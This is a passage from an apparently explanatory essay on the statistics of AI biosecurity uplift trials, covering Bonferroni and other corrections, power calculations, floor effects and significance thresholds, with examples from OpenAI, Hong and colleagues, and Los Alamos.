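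If the model is useless and the correlation between tasks is 0.3, the AI arm will have the higher average score on all five tasks in about 10% of trials, compared with 3% if the tasks are uncorrelated. If the correlation is 0.5, the figure is exactly 1 in 6. The probabilities are a little different for counts of high scorers, partly because the two arms can tie, but correlation between tasks still makes a lead on all five more likely by chance.

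The argument from nine leads out of ten has the same weakness. The probability of getting nine or more heads in ten independent coin flips is about 1%. With two cohorts and a correlation of 0.3 between tasks, the probability of nine or more leads is about 5%, which is still suggestive but far from massively significant.

As a peer reviewer, he complained that OpenAI reported neither the p-value it obtained nor the test it used. The complaint about the test does not fit the current appendix, which lists the one-sided t-tests, the Bonferroni correction and the Mann-Whitney test. The complaint about the p-value is fair for total accuracy, the result that matters most to his argument, because the footnote gives no p-value for it.

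Marcus recommends that the next study use a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test without a Bonferroni correction. This is sound advice, and a trial designed this way would have avoided most of the dispute.

### One endpoint or an average

Naming a single primary endpoint in advance avoids the correction because it leaves only one test. In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues registered completion of the core sequence of three tasks as the primary outcome before participants started. They registered a detailed analysis plan before anyone analysing the data knew which arm each participant was in. Readers therefore can't suspect them of choosing the outcome because of its result.

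Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately as secondary outcomes and did not correct for multiple comparisons, arguing that each task reflects a distinct laboratory skill and that a correction would be "overly conservative". That is reasonable for a reader interested in one particular skill, but a reader who checks all four for any sign of uplift faces a false-alarm rate of up to 19%.

The most favourable result was in cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control arm (p = 0.059). Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the p-value was 0.025. Neither p-value would meet a threshold of 0.0125, so the apparent improvement is rather weak evidence on its own, though it is a good hypothesis to test in another trial.

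A primary endpoint also has to be a good choice, because the researchers are stuck with it. An average over all the tasks is often safer than any single task. Errors on different tasks partly cancel, so the average varies less from person to person than a single score does. If each task score has a standard deviation of 1 and any two tasks have a correlation of ρ, the average of k tasks has a variance of

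(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k.

For five tasks with a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average score is 2.2/5 = 0.44 and the standard deviation is 0.66. If the model adds half a standard deviation on every task, the average also rises by 0.5, but its standard deviation is smaller, so the standardized effect size is 0.5/0.66 = 0.75. With 25 people per arm, power at an alpha of 0.05 rises from 55% to about 85%. A trial with one task would need about 57 people per arm to reach the same power.

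The gain shrinks as the tasks become more correlated, and there is none if they measure exactly the same thing. At a correlation of 0.6, the effect size is 0.61 and the power is about 69%.

Averaging works badly when a model helps with only one task, because the tasks without uplift dilute the average. The next table compares the options for 25 people per arm and five tasks with a correlation of 0.3. In the third column, the model adds half a standard deviation on every task, and a detection means at least one significant result. In the last column, the model adds a full standard deviation on one task and nothing on the others, and a detection means the test finds that uplift.

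| Analysis | False alarms if there is no uplift | Detects a moderate uplift on every task | Detects a large uplift on one task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tests at 0.05, no correction | 19% | 92% | 97% |
| Five tests at 0.01 (Bonferroni) | Under 5% | 70% | 89% |
| One task named in advance, at 0.05 | 5% | 55% | 97% if it is the right task, otherwise 5% |
| Average of the five tasks, at 0.05 | 5% | 85% | 28% |

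Testing the average score is much better than Bonferroni at detecting a moderate uplift on every task, but much worse at detecting a large uplift on only one. Which kind of uplift is more dangerous depends on the process. If one stage stops nearly everyone, a model that helps only with that stage could matter more than a model that helps a little with all of them. In OpenAI's study, accuracy rose on almost all the tasks in both cohorts, which is the pattern an average detects well. But OpenAI could only have known that after the study, and an average over five unconnected tasks measures general help with finding information rather than the quality of any one plan.

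### Other corrections

Sture Holm published an improvement on the Bonferroni correction in 1979. Researchers order the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with α/m, the second with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first one that fails. Holm's method keeps the family-wise error rate at or below α and never detects fewer effects than Bonferroni. It could not have changed OpenAI's result, because its first step uses the Bonferroni threshold, which none of OpenAI's p-values met.

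In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced a different approach that controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the results that researchers declare significant. Researchers again put the p-values in order, but compare the smallest with α/m, the second smallest with 2α/m, and so on. They find the largest p-value that is below its limit, then declare that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

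Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.008, 0.011, 0.014, 0.018 and 0.022, with the other five above 0.05. None is significant under Bonferroni or Holm, because the smallest, 0.008, is above 0.005. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg method, the fifth p-value has a limit of 0.025, so all five are significant. This method suits a model that helps a little on many tasks, since several moderately small p-values count as evidence together. If the model is useless, any significant result is a false alarm, and the method still limits the chance of getting one or more to 5% when the tests are independent or positively correlated. However, researchers can be less confident in each individual result, because a few of the significant ones may be false alarms.

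Partial pooling replaces the separate tests with one statistical model of all the tasks. The model estimates how much uplift varies between tasks, then moves each task's estimate towards the overall average, moving noisy estimates furthest. This shrinks isolated lucky results without changing alpha. Suppose the average uplift over the tasks is 0.4 standard deviations, and one task shows 0.9. With 25 people per arm, the variance due to chance is 2/25 = 0.08. If real uplift varies between tasks with a variance of 0.04, the model keeps 0.04/(0.04 + 0.08) = one third of the task's distance from the average, and the pooled estimate is 0.4 + 0.5/3 = 0.57.

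Hong and colleagues used partial pooling in a Bayesian analysis that also allowed for differences in participants' skill. On the core sequence, the AI arm's observed success rate was 0.79 times the control arm's, but the pooled model estimated a ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The AI arm had done better on four of the five individual tasks, and the model used those results to inform its estimate for the sequence. Pooling is sensible with so few completions, but it assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform estimates for another. Hong and colleagues added the analysis after the trial, so it lacks the protection that preregistration gives their primary result.

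In their trial of 527 participants, Gupta and colleagues kept the Bonferroni correction and added a minimum effect size. They counted an uplift as material only if a score rose significantly after correction, and by at least 10% of its range, in both comparisons, with new plans and with revised ones.

This rule allows a finding on any one of several scores, which raises the chance of a false alarm and justifies a correction. But it also requires success in both comparisons, which makes false alarms rarer and misses more common. If each comparison had a 60% chance of detecting a real uplift, and the two were independent, both would detect it only 36% of the time. A trial with this rule can easily miss a real improvement, even with several hundred participants.

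Even a trivial uplift will be statistically significant in a large enough trial, whatever correction is applied. Requiring a minimum effect addresses this problem. By this standard, the experts' gain in OpenAI's study was borderline, at 0.88 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or 9.8% of the range.

### When to correct

Marcus's objection resembles earlier criticisms of multiple-comparison corrections, which statisticians have debated for decades. Kenneth Rothman (1990) argued in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* that a correction assumes chance explains everything in the data, which scientists rarely have reason to believe. He added that corrections reduce false positives only by making researchers miss more real effects. Thomas Perneger (1998), in *What's Wrong with Bonferroni Adjustments*, thought it absurd that the interpretation of one comparison should depend on how many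 others the researchers made. He preferred that researchers describe which tests they ran and why, and let readers judge.

In *Adjusting for Multiple Testing—When and How?* (2001), Ralf Bender and Stefan Lange defended correction for a narrower purpose. They held that confirmatory studies need it when researchers combine several tests into one final conclusion or decision, but that exploratory studies can do without it as long as nobody presents their results as confirmed.

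Their distinction fits uplift trials well, because the need for a correction depends on what the developer will do with the results. If a significant result on any task would lead the developer to restrict a model, all the tests inform one decision and each adds to the chance of restricting a harmless model, so a correction is appropriate. If the developer wants to know which stage of a process needs better safeguards, each test addresses a separate question, and the developer can report uncorrected p-values as long as it also reports how many tests it ran. If the decision depends on a single preregistered average, no correction is needed.

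OpenAI described its study as an early version of a "tripwire", a signal that a model needs more caution and further testing. Some correction was reasonable for a tripwire that any of 50 tests could set off. But the correction doesn't require a family-wise error rate of 5%. A developer more concerned about misses could accept a rate of 20% over ten tests and use a threshold of 0.02 for each. A tripwire based on one average would have been simpler and, for the pattern OpenAI observed, more sensitive.

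Some researchers have moved away from significance tests. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) reports a pilot with ten people and recommends that future studies focus on how uplift happens rather than whether it is significant. This is a sensible use of data from such a small trial and can show where safeguards would help, but a developer cannot use it to determine whether the difference between two groups of five was due to chance.

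OpenAI later ran a similar study of GPT-4o, its next major model. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it assigned experts and novices to the internet, GPT-4o or a version of GPT-4o without refusals, and charted the pass rates for the five stages. Novices as well as experts could now receive the version without refusals, which removes one difficulty in comparing the cohorts. But multiple comparisons are still a problem, because a reader who picks out the largest gap in the chart is choosing one comparison from many after seeing the data, with no alpha to limit how often that choice will be a false alarm.

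## Sample size and the chance of detecting real uplift

A trial with a single primary endpoint needs no correction for multiple comparisons, but it can still miss a large uplift if it has too few participants or a task that hardly anyone can finish. Hong and colleagues ran the largest laboratory trial so far. They did the standard sample-size calculation correctly, but the trial had too little power because far fewer participants succeeded than they had assumed.

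### The number of people a trial needs

Laboratory outcomes are often pass or fail. Let p₁ be the share of the control arm that succeeds and p₂ the share of the AI arm. The observed difference between the arms has a standard error of

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n),

where n is the number of people per arm. For a test to have the desired power, the real difference must lie above zero by the cut-off plus a safety margin. At a one-sided alpha of 0.05 the cut-off is 1.645 standard errors. The margin is 0.84 standard errors for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to that many standard errors and solving for n gives

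n = (cut-off + margin)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)².

Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power and assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core sequence of three tasks. The formula then gives

n = 2.93² × (0.153 + 0.241)/0.216² ≈ 72 people per arm.

A slightly more careful calculation, which sets the cut-off using the average success rate of the two arms, gives the 75 participants per arm that they report. They aimed for 160 participants to allow for dropouts and enrolled 153.

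The 18.8% came from pilot simulations of the three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and the production of a harmless virus. With success rates of 53%, 58.5% and 42% in the control group, 13% of people would complete the sequence by passing all three tasks if the tasks were independent. Hong and colleagues assumed that people who did well at cell culture would also tend to do well at virus production, with a correlation of 0.4, which raises the figure to 18.8%.

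The plan also assumed a powerful model, one that would raise the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. This would more than double the success rate and multiply the odds of success by 2.9.

### What happened in the trial

Few people in either arm completed the core sequence, and the AI arm did no better than the control arm (p = 0.759). The next table compares the planned and observed success rates. The observed rates for cloning and virus production were calculated from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues published.

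| | Control arm, assumed | Control arm, observed | AI arm, assumed | AI arm, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| Core sequence | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The plan's predictions were least accurate for cloning. Hong and colleagues expected more than half of the control arm to complete the task, but fewer than one in five did. They also expected the models to help most with this task, by 27 percentage points, but the AI arm did slightly worse than the control arm. In their discussion, they write that the control arm's success at cell culture was much higher than anticipated, which is hard to reconcile with a plan that assumed 53%.

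Success was rare even though the researchers had relaxed some of the criteria. On the second day, when few participants were passing the preliminary pipetting task, they added a lower standard that let people move on. After the trial, but before the analysts knew who was in which arm, they cut the pass mark for virus production to a fifth of the original because participants had received too little material to reach it.

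Outside forecasters were also too optimistic, though less so. In a companion study, subject-matter experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) predicted success rates of 12% for the control arm and 27% for the AI arm. A trial would need about 118 people per arm to detect that difference with 90% power. If the forecasters had been right, the actual trial, with 76 people in one arm and 77 in the other, would have had about 76% power and would have missed the uplift about one time in four.

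Dropouts reduced the power further. Twenty-five participants left early or attended too few sessions, and the main analysis counted them as non-completers. The trial had only three more people than the calculation required, which left almost no margin for dropouts. If the planned success rates had held among those who stayed and none of the 25 had finished, power would have fallen from 90% to about 83%. The low completion rates reduced power much more.

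### Why rare success destroys power

With 5 completions in the control arm, the AI arm would have needed at least 13 (17% of the arm) for a significant result, more than two and a half times the control rate. The trial was planned around about 14 expected completions in the control arm and 31 in the AI arm.

The formula shows how quickly the required number rises. For a model that doubles the success rate, p₂ = 2p₁, and with 90% power the formula reduces to

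n = 8.56 × (3/p₁ − 5).

If 18.8% of controls succeed, detecting a doubling of the success rate takes about 94 people per arm. If 6.6% succeed, it takes about 350 per arm, or 700 in total, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues enrolled. At 1%, it takes over 2,500 per arm. A doubling is harder to distinguish from chance when success is rarer, because the difference between the arms shrinks in proportion to the success rate, while chance variation shrinks only with the square root of that rate.

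Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the control arm's observed success rate of 6.6%, their trial had 36% power to detect the effect of a model that doubles the odds of success and 73% for one that triples them. These models would raise the success rate to about 12% and 17%. The normal approximation gives slightly lower power, 33% and 67%. The exact test they eventually used is stricter when successes are few, and an approximation that allows for this gives roughly 24% and 57%.

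By the researchers' own figures, the trial still had about 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3, close to the 2.9 it was designed to detect. If the model had only doubled the odds, the trial would have missed the effect nearly two times out of three. The non-significant result is therefore some evidence against the large uplift in the plan, but little evidence against moderate uplift.

### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

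Statisticians call this problem a floor effect. The task is so hard that nearly everyone fails, so the trial has few successes to compare. The opposite is a ceiling effect, where nearly everyone succeeds without help and the model has little room to raise the success rate. The next table shows how many people a trial needs for 90% power if the model triples the odds of success.

| Control arm's success rate | AI arm's success rate | Difference | People needed per arm |
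|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2 points | 870 |
| 6.6% | 17% | 11 points | 150 |
| 20% | 43% | 23 points | 66 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 points | 60 |
| 80% | 92% | 12 points | 130 |
| 95% | 98% | 3 points | 510 |

By this measure, the best tasks are ones that roughly a fifth to a half of the control arm can do. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States recommend harder tasks in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They argue that very few or none of the control arm should be able to finish, because a task that most controls can complete cannot reveal uplift.

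A trial with 76 people in the control arm and 77 in the AI arm can usually detect a model that makes an otherwise impossible task possible. If nobody in the control arm finishes, 5 completions in the AI arm are enough for a significant result (p = 0.03). If the model raises the success rate from zero to 10%, about 89% of such trials would produce a significant result. If it raises the rate from 6.6% to 16.6%, also a 10-point gain, only about half would. But if the model helps people through most of an otherwise impossible task without getting them to the end, nobody finishes in either arm, and a trial that records only completion cannot detect the help.

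Researchers can't easily judge a task's difficulty in advance. Suppose they pilot a task with 20 people without AI and 4 succeed. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 8% to 42%. If the true rate is 42%, they need about 20 people per arm to detect a doubling, but if it is 8%, they need about 270. Hong and colleagues conclude that future trials may need larger pilots or more time for participants to finish. They had little chance to adapt their own trial because they randomized all 153 people in one batch. Researchers who recruit in waves could check the overall success rate after the first wave, without comparing the arms, and then revise the target sample size.

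The Los Alamos researchers suggest splitting a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, which keeps the success rates from multiplying. In Hong and colleagues' plan, each of the three tasks had a control success rate between 42% and 58.5%, well within the useful range, but requiring participants to pass all three lowered the rate to 18.8%. However, scores for separate segments measure something slightly different from the ability to build a weapon, which requires completing every stage.

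### Calculating power after the result is known

After a disappointing result, researchers often calculate the trial's power to detect the effect it observed. This calculation adds no information beyond the p-value. If the observed difference is z standard errors above zero, the power to detect a real difference of that size, at a one-sided alpha of 0.05, is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 − z. Both this probability and the p-value depend only on z.

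In the invented trial of 100 students, z was 1.5 and the p-value was 0.067, which gives an "observed power" of 44%. A result exactly at the cut-off always gives 50%, and anything short of it gives less, so every non-significant result appears to come from an underpowered trial, whatever the trial's size. The calculation would make no sense for the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which the AI arm did worse than the control arm. The observed power there is about 2%, which is the probability of declaring uplift if the models actually make people perform slightly worse.

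Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing odds ratios of 2 and 3 independently of the difference they observed. Readers can run the same calculation for other sizes of uplift. The control arm's success rate did come from the data, and with only 5 successes in 76 it is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 14%. Over that range, the normal approximation gives a power of about 41% to 88% to detect an odds ratio of 3. The published 73% is therefore a legitimate but rough estimate.

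### Ten people at Los Alamos

The Los Alamos trial was a pilot with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and five could use only the internet. All attempted a routine three-day procedure with harmless bacteria, in which each day's work depended on the previous day's.

At the first attempt, 3 of the 5 people with AI succeeded, compared with 1 of the 5 controls. Most of the failures came on the second day. All five people with AI passed the first day and three passed the second, while four controls passed the first day and only one passed the second. Everyone who reached the third day finished.

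With numbers this small, we can calculate the p-value by counting. Four people out of ten succeeded, and there are 210 ways to choose which four. If AI makes no difference, all of these are equally likely. In 55 of them, at least three of the four successful people are in the AI arm, so the one-sided p-value is 55/210 = 0.26. A laboratory analysis later confirmed the intended product for only two of the three successful people in the AI arm and for the one in the control arm. If only these three people count as successful, the p-value is 0.5.

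Participants who failed could try again, but the second-attempt results are less useful because experts had first advised those who were stuck. The written account of how many controls eventually succeeded is also inconsistent.

A trial with five people per arm often fails to detect even a large uplift. At an alpha of 0.05, uplift is significant only if the numbers of successes in the model and control arms are 4 and 0, 5 and 0, or 5 and 1. If a model raised the true success rate from 20% to 80%, about 38% of trials would produce one of these results.

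The Los Alamos researchers acknowledge that the pilot had too little power, but they also argue that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for any uplift study, because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and the outcome is too difficult to measure. They would rather collect a detailed description of what participants do at each stage, including the number and type of their mistakes, and give observers' notes as much weight as success rates. They also think uplift studies do not need to produce a single answer, because regulators and developers do not currently use them to make a single go or no-go decision.

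Describing what happened in a trial can point to safeguards that a p-value cannot. In early runs with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model told volunteers to press red buttons on equipment that had none. This suggested a possible safeguard, since a model could refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment.

The argument that people vary too much is weaker, because variation between people is the reason to use statistics. With five people per arm, one unusually skilled person changes the success rate by 20 percentage points, and detailed notes do not remove that problem.

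A company that has promised stronger safeguards above a capability threshold must still decide whether a model has crossed it. Without a rule set in advance, the company can interpret a detailed description of the results to suit its release schedule. The rule must state which results would lead to which action, but it need not be a significance test at 0.05. Researchers can combine a formal test with description, as Hong and colleagues did by also recording how far each participant progressed through each task.

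The Los Alamos researchers offer a rule of thumb instead of a power calculation. They suggest that the number of people in the AI arm should be about 1 divided by the probability that a would-be attacker gives up after a failed attempt. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, this means at least 100 people, and the aim is to observe uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. The link between the two probabilities is unclear, because an attacker's persistence does not determine how often the model helps. A group of 100 is also too small to observe such uplift reliably. If an event happens to 1 person in 100, a group of 100 has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of including at least one case, and a 95% chance would require about 300 people.

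### Significant results from small trials exaggerate the effect

Small trials usually miss real uplift, and when they detect it, they tend to overstate it. In a small trial, only a large observed difference reaches statistical significance, so a modest real effect is detected only when chance makes it look larger. Andrew Gelman and John Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, call the average overstatement among significant results the exaggeration ratio. They recommend calculating it from a plausible effect size taken from outside the data.

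The invented trial with 50 students per arm has a standard error of 4 marks and a cut-off for significance of 6.6 marks. The next table shows what happens if many research groups run this trial and only the significant results count.

| Real uplift | Power | Average uplift in significant trials | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 marks | 13% | 8.6 marks | 4.3 |
| 5 marks | 35% | 9.3 marks | 1.9 |
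| 10 marks | 80% | 11.4 marks | 1.1 |
| 15 marks | 98% | 15.2 marks | 1.0 |

Statistically significant trials give similar estimates whether the real uplift is 2 marks or 5, because the cut-off for significance affects those estimates more than the real uplift does. With 200 students per arm, the cut-off falls to 3.3 marks, and significant trials give an average estimate of 5.7 marks when the real uplift is 5.

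In a pass-or-fail trial with five people per arm, a difference must be at least 80 percentage points to be statistically significant. A reader who saw only the significant results from such trials would conclude that AI turns novices into competent technicians.

The same caution applies to Hong and colleagues' cell culture result. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the AI arm and 62.5% of the control arm succeeded, a significant gain of 17 points. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed a gain of 5 points on this task. If the real gain is 5 points, a test with 64 people per arm will be significant only about 14% of the time, and the significant results will show an average gain of about 19 points. A small real gain combined with good luck could therefore produce a result close to the observed 17 points, though a large real gain would produce it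 more often.

A warning based on an exaggerated result is still correct if the uplift is real. The exaggeration does harm when a developer uses the size of the effect, for instance to decide how strong the safeguards should be or to compare two models. A second trial with more people corrects this, but it will usually find a smaller uplift, which may look like a decrease in the danger.

### What keeps trials small

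Laboratory trials are expensive, partly because participants spend so long in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues' trial scheduled 156 hours of sessions per person, or about 24,000 hours in total. At that rate, the 700 participants needed to detect a doubling from 6.6% would take about 109,000 hours. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study, and each needed a workstation, materials and safety training. The Los Alamos researchers estimate that designing, approving and running such a study can take weeks to months, and suggest a consortium could share the work. Hong and colleagues had some help of this kind, since their funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies.

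Security concerns also limit recruitment. OpenAI raised the concern that each participant in a study like its own learns hazardous information. Halving the standard error requires four times as many participants, which exposes four times as many people to that information. Hong and colleagues reduced the danger by using non-pathogenic materials and unconnected tasks, so nobody practised a complete dangerous procedure. However, this meant that their trial measured skills related to a dangerous procedure rather than the ability to carry one out. They also asked an advisory board that included national security specialists to assess the risks of publishing.

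Experts are harder to recruit than students because there are fewer of them and their time costs more. Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 trial by the AI company Anthropic that split 30 experts into three arms and found no significant uplift. If the arms were equal in size, comparing two of them would give about 30% power to detect an uplift of half a standard deviation. They also list a 2025 Anthropic laboratory trial with eight people that found "no evidence of uplift". With four people in each arm and a pass-or-fail outcome, the result would be significant only if everyone in one arm passed and everyone in the other failed.

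By the time a trial has enough participants, the models in it may be out of date. During the eight weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the AI arm received both partway through. The results appeared six months after the last session. The Los Alamos researchers therefore do not think it is practical to run a laboratory trial for every new model. They propose running one or a few large trials to find out exactly where AI helps, then building a benchmark to test those points, which developers can apply cheaply to later models.

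Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, give a reason to expect different results from newer models. With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, they reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from Hong and colleagues' AI arm to see where people failed at molecular cloning. Before starting lab work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as requesting the correct ones. But many had requested several options, and only 29 used a workable combination in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

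The models had often given wrong advice at this step. Joe Torres, a senior member of Hong and colleagues' team, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes.

A better model might therefore produce a larger effect, which would be easier to detect. Suppose it had led all 60 people to a workable choice and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 of the 77 people in the AI arm, or 32%, would have completed the cloning task, compared with 18% of the control arm. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the people who chose correctly in the real trial may also have been better at lab work. Even so, a trial of the same size would have only about 63% power to detect the difference on that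 one task.

No newer laboratory trial with novices has replaced this evidence. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) still cites the 153-person trial for uplift in the laboratory. The AI developer Reflection says in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) that its laboratory trials are at an early stage. Reflection also ran a small trial in which novices planned a hazardous procedure on paper, but it describes the study as not statistically significant.

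That trial compared Reflection's model, Beam, with Kimi K3, an existing model, rather than with the internet alone. The difference between two capable models is likely to be small, so a small trial has little chance of detecting it. Reflection also excluded a participant who did not complete the study. With so few people, how it treats one dropout can noticeably change the result.

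## Significance levels, cut-off scores and the choice of test

The sample sizes in the previous section assume a one-sided test at an alpha of 0.05. Researchers also have to decide whether to test scores or count passes, and which test to run on the counts. Each choice can change whether the same data seem worrying or reassuring, so it matters who makes it and when.

### The case for 0.005

Hong and colleagues used a significance level of 0.05, like most researchers in medicine and psychology. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter level of 0.005 for any new claim that AI causes an effect. Its reasons are that the field is young, so an early false positive could set a bad precedent, that researchers have many ways to analyse their data, and that companies may base decisions about releasing a model on the results. It also recommends replacing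 "significant" and "non-significant" with "suggestive", "strong" and "very strong", and reporting exact p-values with effect sizes and confidence intervals.

The number comes from *Redefine statistical significance* (Benjamin, Berger and colleagues, 2017), a proposal by 72 researchers. It measures evidence with the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. Under reasonable assumptions, a two-sided p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor of only 2.5 to 3.4, and a p-value of 0.005 to one of 14 to 26.

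Their other argument is that a lower threshold reduces the share of significant results that are false alarms. Suppose tests have 80% power and there is one real effect for every ten false hypotheses, which is their estimate for psychology. At a threshold of 0.05, the ten false hypotheses produce 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 false alarms on average and the real effect produces 0.8 detections, so 0.5/1.3 = 38% of significant results are false alarms. At 0.005, with the same power, the share is 0.05/0.85 = 6%.

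This argument is weaker for uplift trials, because a capable chatbot is not unlikely to help a novice. The forecasters in Hong and colleagues' companion study expected the models to more than double the success rate. If real uplift is as likely as none, then with an alpha of 0.05 and 80% power, about 6% of significant results are false positives (0.05/0.85), the same share as in psychology with an alpha of 0.005.

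Benjamin and colleagues also wrote that their proposal concerns "standards of evidence, not standards for policy action", and that the right threshold depends partly on how serious a false positive is relative to a false negative. A company deciding whether to add safeguards is taking a policy action, so it can reasonably act on a result that a scientist would call only suggestive.

Lakens, Adolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Justify your alpha*, replied that no single significance level suits all research. They agreed that p-values just under 0.05 are weak evidence, but thought a cut-off of 0.005 was just as arbitrary. They noted that the Bayes factors of 14 to 26 hold only for two-sided tests of the hypothesis that the effect is exactly zero. Most uplift trials use one-sided tests, so these figures don't apply to them.

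The two groups also disagreed about the replication record. In a large project that repeated psychology studies, 23 of 47 findings with p-values below 0.005 replicated, compared with 11 of 45 with p-values between 0.005 and 0.05. Benjamin and colleagues took this as a sign that the 0.005 level could make findings more replicable. Lakens and colleagues replied that p-hacking, which pushes results to just below 0.05, may explain the second group's lower rate. They wanted researchers to choose an alpha for each study, higher or lower than 0.05, and to justify it before collecting data.

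Hong and colleagues give a reason for the direction of their test but none for its significance level of 0.05. OpenAI's 2024 tests were stricter than they look, because their Bonferroni threshold was probably between 0.001 and 0.005. Neither team chose its significance level by considering how bad a false positive or a false negative would be.

### What a stricter level costs

Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per arm and expected success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. The next table applies other significance levels to that plan, using the formula from the previous section.

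| One-sided alpha | Power with 75 per arm | People per arm for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 98% | 38 |
| 0.05 | 91% | 72 |
| 0.025 (the same cut-off as two-sided 0.05) | 85% | 89 |
| 0.005 | 66% | 126 |
| 0.0025 (the same cut-off as two-sided 0.005) | 57% | 141 |

At a significance level of 0.005, the planned trial would miss the large uplift it was designed to detect about one time in three, instead of one in eleven. Keeping 90% power would take about 1.7 times as many participants. At 0.20, the trial would need only about half the planned number of participants, but it would wrongly flag one in five models that provide no uplift.

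The guideline that sets the 0.005 level does not specify whether the test should be one-sided or two-sided. Benjamin and colleagues had two-sided p-values in mind, so a researcher who follows them strictly faces the disadvantage shown in the last row.

The guidelines recommend planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when there is no better estimate. With 80% power and a one-sided test at 0.005, that requires about 146 to 260 people per arm, compared with 77 to 137 at 0.05. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered samples of more than 1,000 per group, but no biology trial has come near that size. They also recommend that experts review and pilot the framework before anyone uses it to inform policy.

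Lakens and colleagues warned that larger samples would leave less money for replications and push researchers towards people who are easy to recruit. Both would be problems for uplift trials, because experts are already hard to recruit and researchers who test each generation of models only once can't easily tell a chance result from a real effect.

### One-sided and two-sided tests

A one-sided test applies all of alpha to a difference in one direction, while a two-sided test splits it between both directions. In the invented trial of 100 students, a one-sided test at 0.05 gives a significant result if the AI arm leads by at least 6.6 marks. A two-sided test has a false-alarm rate of 2.5% on each side, so the lead has to reach 1.96 × 4 = 7.8 marks, and the power to detect a 10-mark uplift falls from 80% to 71%. The observed lead of 6 marks has a one-sided p-value of 0.067 and a two-sided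 p-value of 0.13.

A one-sided test suits a trial that looks for danger. Whether a model confuses novices or does nothing for them, the result gives no reason to restrict it. A two-sided test can distinguish these cases, but at the same significance level it is more likely to miss real uplift. Hong and colleagues preregistered a one-sided test because their hypothesis had a direction.

A one-sided test for uplift cannot show that AI hindered people, however badly the AI arm does. Suppose that 10 of the 76 controls had completed the core sequence and none of the 77 people with AI had. The one-sided p-value would be 1, the highest possible. A test in the opposite direction would give 0.0007, which is very strong evidence that the models hindered people.

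In the real trial, the AI arm did slightly worse at molecular cloning, and the models' wrong advice may have prevented some participants from getting a result. A one-sided test for uplift does not test for such harm, but the confidence interval still covers both directions.

Researchers have to choose the direction of a one-sided test before they see the data. If they wait to see which arm is ahead and then test in its favour at the 5% level, they will get a false alarm in 10% of trials of a model that has no effect, because each direction contributes 5%.

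### Turning scores into pass or fail

The invented trial compares average scores. Researchers could instead set a pass mark and compare how many people reach it, but that discards information. With a pass mark of 60, for example, a student who scores 59 counts the same as one who scores 10. The next table shows the effect for the same trial, with average scores of 40 and 50 and a standard deviation of 20.

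| What the researchers compare | Control arm passing | AI arm passing | Power with 50 per arm | People per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | – | – | 80% | 50 |
| Pass mark of 45 | 40% | 60% | 64% | 76 |
| Pass mark of 60 | 16% | 31% | 56% | 95 |
| Pass mark of 80 | 2% | 7% | 28% | 269 |

A trial that compares pass rates needs about 50% more participants than one that compares the scores themselves, if the pass mark is in the middle of the range. If hardly anyone reaches the pass mark, it needs more than five times as many as a comparison of scores, because rare success reduces statistical power, as it did in the laboratory trial.

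Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress, and those results look more favourable to AI than the pass rates. They divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI arm had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A model of how far each person got gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped. The AI arm also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner (p = 0.02). Hong and colleagues treat these analyses as exploratory, and progress that ends in failure may never matter. Still, if the trial had recorded only completion of the core sequence, the only result would have been 4 successes against 5.

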